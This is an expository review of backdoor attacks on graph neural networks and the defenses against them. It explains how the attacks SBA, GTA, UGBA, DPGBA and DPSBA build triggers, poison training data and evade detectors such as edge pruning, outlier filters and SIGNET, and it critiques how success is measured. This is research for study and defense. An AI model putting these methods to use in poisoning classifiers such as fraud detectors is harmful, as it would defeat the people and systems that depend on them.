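# Benchmarking backdoor attacks and defenses in graph neural networks for node and graph classification

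## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network, and how is its success measured?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as accounts joined by follows or atoms joined by bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and predicts something about it, such as whether an account is fake or a molecule is toxic. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the network. The network classifies ordinary inputs about as well as a clean network would, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it predicts a class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The trigger may be a subgraph of a few nodes and edges (a subgraph trigger) or a change to the data stored at a node that leaves the edges unchanged (a feature trigger).

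*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) and *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) adapted backdoor attacks from image classifiers to GNNs at about the same time. Each presented its attack as the first backdoor attack on GNNs. A criminal might want a backdoor in a fraud detector, for example, because adding the trigger to any transaction would get it classified as legitimate.

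In an ordinary evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and perturbs an input after training. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that most such attacks on graphs need a new search for every target node, and that the computation required grows as the square of the number of nodes. A backdoor attacker prepares most of the attack before training and can then attack new nodes with little computation.

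### Matrices, message passing and readout

A graph with N nodes enters the network as two tables. The adjacency matrix A has N rows and N columns, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node, holding numbers that encode the node's attributes, such as the words in a paper.

A GNN combines the two tables by message passing: each node repeatedly updates its own vector using the vectors of its neighbors. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one round as

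$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node v after l rounds, which starts as v's row of X, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of v's neighbors. The function φ merges the vectors, for instance by averaging them. W holds weights the network learns, and σ is a nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero.

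Suppose three nodes in a line, a–b–c, have the single features 1, 2 and 6. Suppose also that φ averages a node's feature with those of its neighbors, and that W is 1, so σ changes nothing. After one round, a has (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, b has (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3, and c has (2 + 6)/2 = 4. After a second round, a has (1.5 + 3)/2 = 2.25. c's feature has now reached a through b, although no edge joins a and c. In a network with K rounds, or layers, a node can influence others at most K hops away.

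An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic in two ways. Suppose the network assigns a node to the target class if its value exceeds 4.5 after one round. The attacker can attach a new node d with feature 12 to a, which raises a's value from 1.5 to (1 + 2 + 12)/3 = 5. The attacker can instead raise a's own feature from 1 to 8, which gives (8 + 2)/2 = 5. After one round, the new node leaves b at 3, but the altered feature raises b to 5.33, which puts b in the target class too. A real backdoor does not need such extreme values, because training on poisoned examples adjusts W until the network responds to the trigger.

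To classify a whole graph, the network combines the final node vectors into one vector using a readout function, for example by taking their mean. After one round, the mean for the untouched line is (1.5 + 3 + 4)/3 = 2.83. With d attached, the four values are 5, 3, 4 and 6.5, and the mean rises to 4.63. In a graph of a hundred nodes, the same attachment would barely change the mean.

### Two tasks and two settings

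In node classification the data usually form one large connected graph, and the model predicts a label for each node. The citation network OGB-arxiv, a common benchmark, has 169,343 papers as nodes, about 1.17 million edges and 40 classes. In graph classification the data are many separate graphs with one label each. The Bitcoin dataset of Zhang and colleagues consists of 658 small graphs with 11.5 nodes on average, each showing one transaction and those that exchanged money with it. (Names are a poor guide here: the "Bitcoin" dataset in the experiments of Xi and colleagues is a single graph of 5,664 transactions, for node classification.)

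In graph classification, the attacker poisons whole graphs, which a defender can remove without changing the rest of the dataset. In node classification, the attacker poisons nodes, and message passing carries the trigger's influence to their clean neighbors.

Node classification also has two settings. In the transductive setting, the model trains on a graph in which only some nodes have labels, then predicts labels for the rest. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent during training, as with users who join a social network after the model is trained. The setting also affects how attack success is measured. In their transductive experiments, Xi and colleagues replaced a chosen subgraph with the trigger and measured success over all unlabeled nodes within K hops of it. Inductive studies typically give each test node its own trigger and measure success only on that node.

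### How an attack proceeds

*DShield*, a 2025 defense paper by Yu, Ma and colleagues, divides an attack on node classification into six steps. The attacker obtains the graph, selects the nodes to poison, and generates triggers for them. Someone, usually the victim, trains a model on the poisoned graph. The attacker then adds a trigger to a test node, and the model predicts the target class. The number of poisoned nodes, called the poisoning budget, can be very small. Yu and colleagues used ten on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers.

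For graph classification, Zhang and colleagues sampled some nodes of a training graph at random, replaced the connections among them with the trigger's, and relabeled the graph as the target class. They did this to 5% of the training graphs by default. They used a universal trigger, which is the same fixed pattern for every input. Xi and colleagues trained a generator that produces an adaptive trigger, which differs for each input.

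Either way, the victim's training procedure does the rest. For node classification, Dai and colleagues write what it minimizes as

$$\sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\left(f_\theta(v_i), y_i\right) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_i), y_t\right)$$

where $V_L$ is the set of honestly labeled nodes, $V_P$ the set of poisoned nodes, $\tilde{v}_i$ a node with its trigger, $y_t$ the target class, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The victim's software has no second sum, only a list of training examples, and it fits the attacker's entries along with the others.

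This formula describes a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. This is more realistic when the data owner's own experts assign the labels, but the attack is much harder to carry out. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) adapted three dirty-label attacks to the clean-label rule on PubMed, another citation network. With 100 poisoned nodes, the attacks succeeded on 38.4%, 64.2% and 71.1% of test nodes, and tripling the number of poisoned nodes added less than half a percentage point. They explain that a correctly labeled node already has features and neighbors that account for its label, so the network can learn the label with little reliance on the trigger. In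 a check on Cora, trigger nodes made up at most 42.4% of the three nodes that mattered most to a prediction.

### What the attacker and the defender know

Most of this research assumes that the attacker can read and alter the training graph but does not know which GNN the victim will train. The attacker therefore designs triggers against a surrogate model and expects them to work on the victim's model too. Papers use different names for this setting. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, call it gray-box, while Zhang, Ma and Dai use "black-box" for an attacker who knows no more about the model and cannot change labels. In the survey's scheme, white-box means full access to the model and its training, and black-box means queries plus some training samples. Comparing attacks therefore requires checking each paper's stated assumptions rather than relying on these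 terms.

The defender in these studies holds the poisoned training graph and controls the training. Pan and colleagues assume the defender doesn't know the kind of attack, the poisoned nodes or the target class. Yu and colleagues also assume the defender has no verified clean dataset for comparison, because such datasets are expensive to make. When judging a defense, it matters whether it needs trusted data, because having that data makes the problem easier.

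An attacker can also plant a backdoor by releasing a tampered pretrained model. In the main scenario of Xi and colleagues, the attacker takes a pretrained GNN, changes its weights but not its architecture, and publishes it. The victim adds a classifier on top and fine-tunes the whole model on their own data. The attacker does not know the classifier or the fine-tuning method, and so trains the GNN to give triggered graphs internal vectors close to those of target-class graphs. With only 1% of the victim's kind of data, the attack succeeded on 98.0% of triggered graphs in a molecule-classification task, after pretraining on a different set of molecules. A defender has no poisoned training examples to look for and has only the weights to examine.

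An attacker can also combine the two routes. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) concerns graph foundation models for graphs whose nodes carry text. Developers pretrain these models for reuse across many tasks. In the paper's scenario, the attacker poisons a public graph with trigger subgraphs and trigger phrases, and also tampers with the text encoder that the victim downloads, but has no access to the victim's own graph encoder.

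### Attack success rate and its baseline

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs with } y \neq y_t \text{ that the model assigns to } y_t}{\text{triggered inputs with } y \neq y_t}$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ is needed because, without it, a perfect, unpoisoned model would score 33% on three classes of equal size by classifying the target class correctly.

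Even with the condition in place, an ASR above zero does not prove a backdoor, because a model without one can also misclassify some graphs as the target class. To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues computed the ASR four times on the same test graphs in 2021, with the trigger in neither the training nor the test graphs, only the training graphs, only the test graphs, and both.

| Where the trigger is | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
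|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

On Bitcoin, the target class was "licit". Without any attack, the detector already classified 40% of illicit transactions as licit. Adding the trigger to the test graphs but not the training graphs raised this to 51%. The paper attributes the results in both middle rows to lost accuracy, because triggers in either the training or the test graphs make the classifier worse, and with only two classes, every error on an illicit transaction counts as a success for the attacker. COLLAB, a set of researchers' collaboration networks, has three classes, but the model's errors there tended toward the target class, which had the most training graphs.

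Poisoned training contributed much more to the attack on Twitter than on Bitcoin or COLLAB, although the full attacks have similar scores, from 0.75 to 0.82. Subtracting the test-only row isolates this contribution, which is 0.27 on Bitcoin, 0.58 on Twitter and 0.23 on COLLAB. The Bitcoin figures are based on only 110 illicit test graphs, so the increase from 0.40 to 0.45 is five or six graphs and could be chance, while the increase from 0.51 to 0.78 is about thirty graphs.

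Later work on node classification shows the same thing. Yu and colleagues report the ASR of models trained on graphs without triggers. Across five attacks, it was 8% to 9% on Cora, which has seven classes. On PubMed, which has three, it was 38% to 40% for four of the five attacks. The 38.4% ASR that one clean-label attack reached on PubMed may therefore be no higher than it would be without poisoning, though the two papers may have used different target classes.

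The baseline also affects how to interpret results for defenses. On PubMed, an attack designed to evade DShield had an ASR of 88.7% without the defense and 32.6% with it. A model trained without triggers had an ASR of 40.2%, so most of the remaining 32.6% is probably ordinary error rather than a surviving backdoor.

The choice of target class also changes the baseline. Xi and colleagues always targeted the smallest class to limit the effect of class imbalance. Zhang and colleagues targeted label 1 throughout, which in COLLAB covers 1,589 of 3,321 training graphs.

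### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs that carry no trigger, and the clean accuracy drop is how far it falls below that of a model trained without poison. On the Twitter dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.71 for the clean model and 0.69 for the backdoored one, a drop of 0.02. They use "clean accuracy" only for the first number and call the second "backdoor accuracy", but most later papers do not. An attacker needs the drop to be small because a victim who tests the model on clean data may otherwise refuse to deploy it. *BadImplant* (2026), an attack on graph classification with several target classes at once, still reports these three quantities.

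*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows a common protocol for node classification. It sets aside 20% of the graph for testing, adds triggers to half of that portion to compute ASR, and leaves the other half clean to compute accuracy.

ASR and clean accuracy must be reported together, because a broken model can have an ASR of 0%. In the DShield experiments on Flickr, a network of images, a defense that randomly subsamples the graph reduced the ASR of seven dirty-label attacks to exactly 0% with one type of GNN. Clean accuracy was 40.35% in all seven cases, compared with about 49% without the defense. The identical accuracy suggests that the model assigned nearly all nodes to a single class other than the target class.

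### Measures of stealth

An attack can score well on both counts and still fail if the victim finds and deletes the triggers. Xi and colleagues measured stealth by comparing the shapes of clean and triggered graphs, using average degree (the number of edges per node), eccentricity (the distance from a node to the one farthest from it) and algebraic connectivity (which is low when a graph is easy to cut in two). The average degree changed by less than 0.016 in their graph-classification tests. A feature trigger by definition changes none of the three, so these measures cannot distinguish a crude feature trigger from a subtle one.

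Other measures compare node features. They rely on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other, as when papers cite papers on the same subject. An edge between two very different nodes is therefore suspicious. The usual test is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Dai and colleagues removed the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity from OGB-arxiv. This reduced the ASR of Xi and colleagues' attack from 94.8% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 64.5%. Dai and colleagues then built an attack whose trigger edges must all exceed a similarity threshold.

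A different test detected that attack. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a similarity of exactly 1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that the new triggers matched their neighbors in direction but had unusually large values. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and used the reconstruction error as an outlier score, since such a network reconstructs unusual nodes badly. Discarding the 3% of samples with the highest error on PubMed cut the attack's ASR from 92.3% to 0%. The same filter did not remove random triggers, which resembled ordinary nodes, but their ASR was only about 30% to begin with, which may not count as success on PubMed. A claim that an attack is "unnoticeable" therefore means little unless the detector is specified.

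Pan and colleagues propose a measure that applies to both kinds of trigger, feature-based homophily, which is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbors. On OGB-arxiv, it averaged 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for nodes with a feature trigger, even though the attack changes no edges. On Flickr, the values were 0.32 for clean nodes and 0.31 under the same attack, a difference too small to identify poisoned nodes.

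## How do subgraph triggers work?

An attacker building a subgraph trigger chooses how many nodes it contains, how they connect, what features they have and where in the graph they go. In the earliest attack, most of these choices were random. Later attackers trained neural networks to make them, at first to raise the success rate and then, increasingly, to evade detectors.

### Random subgraphs

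An attacker who poisons images can stamp the same patch into the same corner of every picture. Graphs have no corners, because their nodes have no coordinates and their sizes differ. In the attack that later papers call SBA, Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the trigger purely by its connections. It has a size t, which is its number of nodes, and a density ρ, which is the share of possible edges that it contains:

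$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

Here e is the number of edges. Four nodes form six pairs, so a four-node trigger with three edges has a density of 0.5.

The attacker generates the trigger with the Erdős–Rényi random graph model, which joins each pair of nodes with probability ρ. The trigger's edges then replace the existing edges among t randomly chosen nodes. The edges between these nodes and the rest of the graph stay the same, as does the number of nodes. In all three of the paper's datasets, a node's only feature was its degree, so the trigger changes the feature matrix as well as the adjacency matrix.

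The Twitter dataset has the networks of 1,481 users, each of whom the classifier must label fake or genuine, and COLLAB has 5,000 graphs. The classifier was trained on two-thirds of each dataset. By default, the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, rounded up: 3 on Bitcoin, 13 on Twitter and 15 on COLLAB. Its density was 0.8, so a Twitter trigger has about 62 edges, while 13 random users in the same network would have about 41 edges between them. These settings produced the ASRs of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.75 in the baseline comparison above.

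This trigger does not depend on a particular GNN, so the attacker needs no surrogate model. On the Twitter dataset, the ASR was 0.82 against GIN, a GNN that sums neighbors' vectors, and 0.81 and 0.84 against two architectures with more elaborate pooling.

The trigger is a random subgraph because a complete one, with every pair of nodes joined, would be easier for a defender to find. A complete subgraph would stand out even more, but a defender could simply search for complete subgraphs. When Zhang and colleagues ran a search for dense subgraphs and gave it the trigger's exact size, it located the random trigger in 13% of the triggered Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs. They also tried two generators whose output looks more like a natural network, with short paths between nodes or a few highly connected hubs. Both had lower success rates than the Erdős–Rényi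 trigger, probably because a GNN has more trouble telling a natural-looking trigger from the rest of the graph. Every later attack has had to deal with this trade-off between how natural the trigger looks and how often the attack succeeds.

One experiment suggests that the network does not learn the exact trigger. The attacker drew a new subgraph of the same size and density for every poisoned and every test graph, instead of reusing one, and the ASR on Twitter fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. The paper suggests this is because the random triggers are structurally similar and may even be identical apart from the order of their nodes. But identical triggers would be very rare with 13 nodes and about 62 edges. More likely, the network learned a general property, such as an unusually dense patch or a group of nodes with raised degrees. If so, searching the training data for one repeated subgraph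 is the wrong way to detect the attack.

### Learning the trigger

Xi and colleagues replaced chance with optimization. In their attack, GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), a trained generator chooses the trigger's edges and features, and a search chooses which part of the graph to overwrite. Because the attacker cannot see the victim's classifier, the attack works on the vector that the tampered GNN produces for a whole graph. It uses two losses:

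$$\ell_{atk} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(m(G; g_t)) - f_\theta(G') \rVert_2 \qquad \ell_{ret} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_0}(G) \rVert_2$$

In the attack loss, $m(G; g_t)$ is a graph from another class with the trigger $g_t$ inserted, and $G'$ is a graph from the target class. The attack loss is small when the tampered network $f_\theta$ produces similar vectors for these two graphs. The retention loss is small when $f_\theta$ and the original network $f_{\theta_0}$ produce similar vectors for each clean graph.

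The best trigger depends on the network's weights, and the best weights depend on the trigger. Xi and colleagues write this as an optimization on two levels:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t} \ell_{atk}(\theta^*(g_t), g_t) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_{\theta} \ell_{ret}(\theta, g_t)$$

An exact solution would require retraining the network after every small change to the trigger, so the attacker alternates between updating the weights and updating the trigger. With the trigger fixed, the attacker adjusts the weights in one or more small steps to reduce the retention loss. The attacker then adjusts the trigger by one step to reduce the attack loss, calculated with the weights as they would be after one more update. These approximations accumulate errors, so the attacker retrains the network properly from time to time, for instance every 20 rounds.

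As printed, GTA's retention loss contains only clean graphs, and the original weights already minimize it, so the network would never learn to respond to the trigger. The notation $\theta^*(g_t)$ and the periodic retraining both imply that triggered graphs enter the training somewhere, but anyone who reimplements GTA from the equations alone has to decide how.

To keep the alteration small, the attacker overwrites the subgraph that has the same number of nodes as the trigger and needs the fewest edge additions and deletions to match it. Even finding an exact copy of a given subgraph is computationally hard in general. The attack uses a backtracking search that pairs the trigger's nodes with the graph's nodes one at a time, counts the mismatched edges, and abandons a partial match once it is worse than the best complete match so far.

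The generator then tailors the trigger to the subgraph it will replace. A graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbor, turns every node i of that subgraph into a vector $z_i$ that summarizes its features and surroundings. The generator multiplies these vectors by a learned matrix $W_c$ and joins two trigger nodes if the cosine similarity of the results is at least 0.5. If the results are (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, their similarity is 0.71 and the nodes get an edge, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0 and do not. A second learned function gives each trigger node its features:

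$$\tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

The trigger and the choice of subgraph it replaces depend on each other, so the attack starts from a random subgraph and updates the two in turn, up to three times by default.

Xi and colleagues built two variants with a universal trigger to measure what adaptation contributes. In the first, the trigger is a complete subgraph whose nodes all share one optimized feature vector. In the second, the trigger has optimized edges and a separate optimized feature vector for each node. The table gives the ASR in percent. In the graph tasks, the attacker holds 1% of the victim's kind of data.

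| Task | Universal, complete | Universal, optimized | Adaptive (GTA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin transactions (nodes) | 52.1 | 68.6 | 89.7 |
| Facebook pages (nodes) | 42.6 | 59.6 | 69.1 |
| Windows programs (graphs) | 87.2 | 94.4 | 100 |
| AIDS molecules (graphs) | 92.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Toxic molecules (graphs) | 83.5 | 86.0 | 96.4 |

Adapting the trigger helps in every case, but the gain over the better universal trigger is 21 percentage points for node classification on Bitcoin and only 1.5 points for graph classification on AIDS. The paper's explanation is that a single large graph has more varied local structures than a small molecule, so one fixed pattern suits fewer places. However, the default settings also differed. The attacker could alter every feature of a trigger node in the graph tasks but only 10% of them in the node tasks, which restricted the universal triggers. Facebook's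 features are also binary, which probably limited every trigger variant on that dataset.

The absolute ASR figures for the node tasks may be too high. They cover all unlabeled nodes near the trigger, and the paper's definition of ASR does not exclude nodes that already belong to the target class, which make up about 27% of the Bitcoin graph. If these nodes are included, some correct predictions count as successful attacks for all three variants, though the variants' ranking would probably not change.

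To see whether an attacker could use subgraph triggers in practice, Xi and colleagues tested them on 211 Android apps, each represented as a graph of methods and the calls between them. Deleting a call could break an app, so the attacker could only add calls that do nothing. With node features unchanged, the attack succeeded on 94.3% of triggered apps, compared with 97.2% for an attacker who could alter any edge. The dataset is so small that this difference amounts to three apps at most. The team confirmed that the modified apps still ran on a device, but a defender who decompiles an app might spot the useless calls and remove them.

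### Attaching triggers to nodes

An attacker can overwrite part of a graph they own, as with an app or a molecule file. In a social network, an attacker cannot change strangers' friendships but can create fake accounts and connect them to a user. Dai and colleagues' Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack (UGBA) therefore attaches new trigger nodes and leaves existing nodes and edges unchanged.

UGBA's generator is simpler than GTA's. It reads only the features $x_i$ of the node under attack and ignores that node's surroundings. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with no message passing, produces a vector from which two learned matrices derive the trigger's features and edges:

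$$h_i = \text{MLP}(x_i), \qquad X_i^g = W_f h_i, \qquad A_i^g = W_a h_i$$

For a three-node trigger on OGB-arxiv, where each paper has 128 features, $X_i^g$ has 3 rows of 128 numbers and $A_i^g$ is a 3-by-3 table. An edge either exists or does not, so the attack rounds the entries of $A_i^g$ to 0 or 1 when it builds the trigger. Rounding would block training, because a tiny change in an entry usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the training procedure uses the unrounded values to calculate how to adjust the generator.

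The loss that keeps the trigger inconspicuous compares the two ends of every new edge, both the edge that attaches the trigger and the edges inside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i \in V} \sum_{(v_j, v_k) \in E_B^i} \max\left(0,\; T - \text{sim}(v_j, v_k)\right)$$

$E_B^i$ is the set of new edges for node $v_i$, sim is cosine similarity and T is a threshold. With T at 0.8, an edge with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, and an edge with a similarity of 0.9 adds nothing. Raising similarity above the threshold does not reduce the loss further, so the generator can be optimized to make the attack stronger instead. The sum runs over all nodes in the training graph, including those the attacker will not poison, so that the generator also produces inconspicuous triggers for nodes it is applied to later.

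The suitable threshold depends on the graph. Dai and colleagues used 0.8 on OGB-arxiv and 0.5 on Cora, PubMed and Flickr. When they varied the threshold, the attack got past edge pruning on PubMed at values above 0.2 but needed about 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, where connected papers are more alike. An attacker can estimate a reasonable value from the average similarity between connected nodes in the graph.

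The generator practices on a surrogate, a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which roughly averages the vectors of neighboring nodes. The surrogate trains on the poisoned graph just as a victim would. The generator then adjusts its triggers to lower

$$\sum_{v_i \in V} \ell\left(f_s(\tilde{v}_i), y_t\right) + \beta \mathcal{L}_c$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate, $\tilde{v}_i$ is node $v_i$ with its trigger and β sets the weight of the similarity loss. The surrogate takes five steps for each step of the generator. Unlike GTA, UGBA does not look ahead to how the surrogate's weights will respond, which saves computation. On OGB-arxiv, training took 42 seconds on one graphics card, and attacking a test node afterwards took 0.0017 seconds. UGBA also chooses which nodes to poison by clustering them rather than at random.

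To compare their attack with older ones, Dai and colleagues had to adapt those attacks to this setting. They made two versions of SBA, both with random edges. SBA-Samp copies trigger features from randomly chosen real nodes, and SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real features. Their version of GTA keeps a trained generator but poisons data instead of tampering with a pretrained model, and it attaches its triggers to random nodes. Many later papers use these adaptations as baselines, so a result for "GTA" in node classification usually comes from an attack that differs in important ways from the original.

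All the attacks used three-node triggers, with 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 80 on Flickr and 160 on OGB-arxiv. The table gives the ASR in percent without defense, averaged over victim models of three architectures.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 34.9 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| SBA-Gen | 42.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| GTA | 90.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 75.0 |
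| UGBA | 97.0 | 92.3 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

Random triggers worked on more than three-quarters of Zhang and colleagues' graphs but fail almost completely on the two larger graphs here. A dense patch of 13 users in a network of 63 is much more conspicuous than three extra neighbors with ordinary features, and a few dozen examples do little to train the victim model to associate those neighbors with any class.

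The learned triggers also transfer to architectures other than the surrogate's, though not equally well. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's ASR was 98.8% against a GCN, 100% against a graph attention network and 91.0% against GraphSAGE. GTA's was 75.2%, 94.3% and 55.5%, respectively. A plausible reason is that an attention network can learn to give a trigger node most of the weight, while GraphSAGE processes a node's own vector separately from its neighbors' and so preserves more of the node's original information.

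Poisoning the training data gives the attacker a considerable advantage. Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with two evasion attacks that also attach new nodes. Against a GCN protected by edge pruning on OGB-arxiv, the evasion attacks succeeded on about 66% of nodes and UGBA on 94%. Against GNNGuard, a GNN built to resist manipulated edges, the evasion attacks succeeded on about 42% and UGBA on about 97%.

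### Training against a detector

The outlier filter described earlier caught UGBA's triggers by their unusually large feature values. An attacker could add a term for feature size to the similarity loss, but a defender could then test for something else. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang and Dai instead train the generator against a second network that learns to recognize triggers. They call the attack DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack).

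The generator has the same form as UGBA's. The second network, a discriminator $f_d$, estimates the probability that a node comes from the original graph. The two train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta_g} \max_{\theta_d} \; \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in T_P} \log\left(1 - f_d(g)\right)$$

$V_s$ is a set of real nodes and $T_P$ is the set of triggers. The discriminator, with weights $\theta_d$, raises the total by assigning real nodes a high probability of being real and triggers a low one. The generator, with weights $\theta_g$, lowers the total by making triggers that the discriminator scores as real. A trigger with a probability of 0.1 contributes log 0.9, or −0.11. If the generator improves the trigger until the discriminator does no better than chance, at 0.5, it contributes log 0.5, or −0.69. This is a generative adversarial network, a method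 first used to produce realistic images.

Ordinary graphs also contain some outliers. If the discriminator were trained to classify these as real, the generator could produce similar ones without being detected. Zhang and Dai therefore train an autoencoder on the clean graph and exclude the nodes it reconstructs badly from the discriminator's real examples.

Triggers that look ordinary are harder for the victim to learn, as the random triggers showed. DPGBA compensates with an additional loss on the surrogate's internal vectors. This loss is lower when different triggered nodes have similar vectors, and when these vectors are closer to those of real target-class nodes than to those of other classes. The attack also weights difficult nodes more heavily. If the surrogate assigns a triggered node to the target class with probability p, that node's weight in the attack loss is $e^{-p}$. A node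 at 0.1 has a weight of 0.90, about twice the 0.41 of a node at 0.9.

Without a defense, DPGBA did about as well as UGBA. Its ASR was 96.7% on Cora, 92.6% on PubMed, 96.4% on Flickr and 95.1% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 95.1%, 92.5%, 94.9% and 98.2% for UGBA. When the defender applied the outlier filter, DPGBA kept an ASR of 93.9%, 91.8% and 94.8% on the first three datasets and between 91.8% and 93.2% on OGB-arxiv, depending on the victim's architecture. The ASR of UGBA and GTA dropped to 0% on all four datasets.

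Two features of this test probably exaggerate the contrast. First, the filter also runs at test time, so every removed trigger or node may be counted as a failed attack, whatever the model would have predicted. This could explain why the ASR is exactly 0%, which is lower than the baselines from ordinary misclassification given earlier for Cora and PubMed. Second, DPGBA's preparation uses DOMINANT, the same autoencoder method that later serves as the filter. Real attackers may not have the advantage of knowing the defender's method. The paper does report that the triggers also got past several other outlier detectors.

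### Clean labels and ordinary-looking graphs

Detectability became a concern in graph classification too. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Yet Effective*, tested older attacks with SIGNET, a detector that gives each graph an anomaly score. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random triggered graph scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means perfect separation. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, all of these attacks were easy to detect, with AUCs between 89% and almost 100%.

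They suspected two causes, rare structures and flipped labels, and reran the attacks under the clean-label rule to separate the two. The tests included two triggers made from motifs, small patterns of connections that recur across a dataset. One trigger used the rarest motif and the other used the most common. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR, labels flipped | AUC, labels flipped | ASR, clean-label | AUC, clean-label |
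|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph (SBA) | 85.4 | 98.1 | 37.1 | 61.0 |
| GTA | 93.2 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Rare motif | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.4 | 97.7 |
| Common motif | 56.1 | 89.4 | 1.8 | 71.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that flipped labels make an attack stronger and easier to detect. That fits the random subgraph and the common motif, but it hardly applies to GTA, which lost 1.3 points of ASR and remained almost perfectly detectable. It is also unclear how a flipped label could directly raise the detection score, because the detector in the paper's formula takes only the graph as input. Part of the change may be due to the clean-label attacks poisoning different graphs. The comparison of motifs is easier to interpret, since the common motif was harder to detect and much less effective.

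Their own attack, DPSBA (Distribution-Preserving Stealthy Backdoor Attack), applies the idea behind DPGBA to whole graphs and keeps all labels correct. The attacker first trains a surrogate model on clean data, then selects the target-class graphs that the surrogate considers least likely to be in that class. A trigger is most useful to the network for classifying these graphs, which fits Zhang, Ma and Dai's explanation of why ordinary clean-label attacks fail.

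The attacker then picks a few influential nodes in each graph and overwrites their connections and features. One generator takes the existing connections among these nodes and produces new ones, and another does the same for their features. The connection generator may give different values for the two directions of an edge, so the attack averages them and keeps the edge if the result exceeds 0.5. Each generator has its own discriminator, a GCN that takes the whole graph as input for connections and a plain network for features. Training alternates between connections and features and updates the surrogate after each phase.

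Wang and colleagues tested four-node triggers on four datasets of proteins and chemical compounds. They used half of each dataset for training, poisoned 5% of the training graphs and chose the smallest class as the target. The results below are percentages for a GCN victim. GTA flips labels in these tests, but DPSBA does not.

| Dataset | GTA: ASR | GTA: AUC | DPSBA: ASR | DPSBA: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
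| PROTEINS_full | 73.2 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| AIDS | 93.2 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 72.7 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 99.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 69.0 |
| ENZYMES | 95.3 | 71.2 | 96.7 | 66.1 |

DPSBA matches GTA's success rate under a stricter rule and is considerably harder to detect on three of the four datasets. The discriminators account for most of the stealth but lower the attack success rate (ASR). Without them, the AUC on AIDS rose to 93.7% and the ASR to 99.5%. On PROTEINS_full, the AUC rose from 60.1% to 90.2% and the ASR from 73.9% to 90.9%.

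Whether DPSBA's triggers are harder to detect again depends on the detector. On AIDS, the detector OCGIN reached an AUC of 86.5% against DPSBA, well above SIGNET's 72.7%. GLocalKD scored 31.5%, which the paper counts as a failure to detect the triggers. But an AUC that far below 50% means that GLocalKD tends to rank triggered graphs as more normal than clean ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 68.5%.

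The attack also needs tuning for each dataset. In FRANKENSTEIN, even small changes to features are conspicuous, so the attacker has to stop training the feature generator early and rely on connections. The clean-label rule also limits the attack because every poisoned graph must come from the target class. AIDS has 2,000 molecules, 400 of them in the smaller class. Poisoning 5% of the training half means altering about 50 graphs, a quarter of the target-class graphs available for training.

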